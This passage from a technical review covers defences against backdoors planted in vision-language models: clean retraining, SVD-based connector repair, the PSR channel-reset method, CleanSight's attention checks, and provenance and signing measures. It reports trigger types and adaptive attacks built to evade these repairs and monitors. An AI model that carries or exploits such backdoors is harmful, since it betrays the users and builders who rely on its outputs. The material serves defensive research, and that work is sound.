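In 14 of the 24 cases, the backdoor still worked at least 89% of the time. In nine, its success rate fell below 4%, but in one of those nine the model's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 80.4% to 0.2%. In the remaining case, the backdoor worked 36.5% of the time.

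All 12 backdoors triggered by a patch survived clean training. Clean training removed nine backdoors, all with triggers that alter the whole image by blending in another picture, warping it slightly or hiding a faint signal in it. This may be because training on ordinary photographs changes how the connector handles signals spread across the image, but not how it handles the patch, which resembles nothing in those photographs.

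Poisoning without a trigger, as in Shadowcast, should be easier to undo if the clean data includes enough accurate examples of the same subject, but none of these studies tested that.

### After training: repairing the connector

If clean retraining is unreliable, a builder could try to remove only the parts of the model that hold the backdoor. To examine where those parts are, *ProjLens* planted four kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 by fine-tuning only the connector, then compared the connector's weights before and after.

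They found no neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the overall change in the weights was spread over many directions. But only a few of those directions mattered for the backdoor. The researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits the change in a weight matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size:

change in weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first piece moves the output in the direction u₁ by an amount proportional to σ₁ and to how far the input points in the direction v₁. For one backdoor that made the model refuse to answer questions, removing the largest piece from the connector's second layer raised accuracy from 6.0% to 65.6%. Adding the three largest pieces from each layer to a clean connector recreated the backdoor, with a success rate of 75.4%.

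This repair did not work for every backdoor. When the backdoor added a fixed sentence to captions, removing pieces from the first layer raised the caption score from 0.37 to only 0.42 at best, and removing them from the second layer lowered the score.

Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a different signal. A change of the same small size increases a connector's loss on clean examples more if the connector is backdoored. PSR looks for the output channels responsible for this larger increase. Each output channel produces one of the numbers in a layer's output.

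PSR gives every channel a starting score of 1. Using 256 clean examples, it finds the changes of up to 1.6% in the channels' outputs that increase the loss most, then lowers the scores of the most sensitive channels. It repeats this for 1,000 rounds, then resets the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer to their values before fine-tuning.

PSR reduced success rates from above 90% to at most 1.7% in all 24 cases. Part of this reduction comes from undoing some of the fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues reset the same number of channels at random, Qwen3-VL's success rates on question answering fell to between 4% and 13%. On captioning, random resets left rates between 16% and 68%, so the choice of channels also matters. Resetting all the channels would remove the backdoor completely, but Qwen3-VL's captioning score would fall to 68.8, compared with at least 123 after PSR.

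Liu and colleagues also tried to train backdoors that would survive PSR. The most sophisticated version simulated the whole repair during training. After the real repair, none of these backdoors worked more than 2.9% of the time.

Both studies trained only the connector, so the backdoor had to form there. Instruction tuning usually changes the language model too, and Liu and colleagues have not tested PSR on backdoors in the language model. PSR also needs the original connector weights, which a company may not have if it received only the finished model.

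### At use: checking each request

A company that can't repair a model can still check the images users send. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* describes CleanSight, which does this without changing the model's weights. In a few middle layers, it measures the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the user's text. A trigger draws attention away from the text, making the ratio unusually high.

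CleanSight learns the normal range from 200 clean examples and flags requests more unusual than 99% of them. In a flagged request, it stops the image vectors that receive the most attention from further influencing the answer. Flagging matters because blocking vectors in every request lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions from 62.6% to 52.5% in one test.

Across six attacks and four datasets, CleanSight cut attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 from at least 92% to at most 4.7%. On Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, it cut the success rates of three attacks from 100% to zero, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points. It also worked when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and when the backdoor came from LoRA fine-tuning instead of changes to the connector.

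The researchers tried three ways of training a backdoor to hide its effect on attention. The attacks then succeeded at most 7.4% of the time, and CleanSight wrongly flagged up to 8% of clean requests.

### What the defences need and where they overlap

| Defence | What it needs | Extra computation | Test against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | The dataset and two public encoders | One analysis of the dataset | Yes, and one attack partly succeeded |
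| BYE | The dataset and control of training | A second round of fine-tuning | Only with several patches |
| DiSP | The dataset, control of training and a diffusion-based model | New responses for every example and a second round of fine-tuning | None reported |
| PSR | Original connector weights and 256 clean examples | One repair | Yes, at most 2.9% success |
| CleanSight | Access to the model's attention and 200 clean examples | A check on every request | Yes, at most 7.4% success |

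These success rates aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and poisoning rates differ. A builder could combine several defences, for example by filtering a dataset before training and checking requests afterwards.

The tests of the four defences that act during or after training all use triggers in images, but text triggers were more reliable in *BackdoorVLM*'s comparison. BYE checks for concentrated attention on image patches, and CleanSight checks for attention moving from text to image, so a trigger word in the user's question might produce neither signal. TraceGuard is the only one of the five defences tested on Shadowcast and on an attack that poisons only text.

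### Measures that do not depend on detection

Builders can also make it harder to plant examples, or easier to remove them once someone discovers a problem.

A provenance record lists where each example came from and who changed it. It can't show that an example is safe, but if a source turns out to be compromised, the builder can remove everything that came from it and retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on it. The "audio receipts" that Deitke and colleagues kept for PixMo's spoken descriptions are a limited form of provenance record. It is hard to tell how many companies keep full records, since training data is among the things they disclose least.

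Most of the web-image datasets in Carlini and colleagues' study adopted file hashes, which can also protect models. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* points out that anyone can detect unauthorised changes to an open model's encoder and language model by comparing them with the official release. This works only for parts that nobody has legitimately fine-tuned, and a hash doesn't protect against a file that was poisoned from the start.

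A signed release includes a digital signature from the publisher that users can verify. Someone who took over the publisher's account on a dataset hub could replace the files but could not sign them without the private key. A dishonest publisher could still sign a poisoned dataset. It isn't clear how many publishers of instruction data sign their releases.

A builder can also limit how much data comes from any one source. *Vision-Flan* caps the number of examples per task to keep its data balanced, but limits by source for security don't seem to be an established practice. They could help against attacks that need a certain share of the data. But if a few hundred examples are enough, as in Souly and colleagues' text-only models, even a 1% limit would let one source supply far more than that, up to 243,000 of FineVision's samples. A limit low enough to prevent such an attack would exclude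 most useful datasets.
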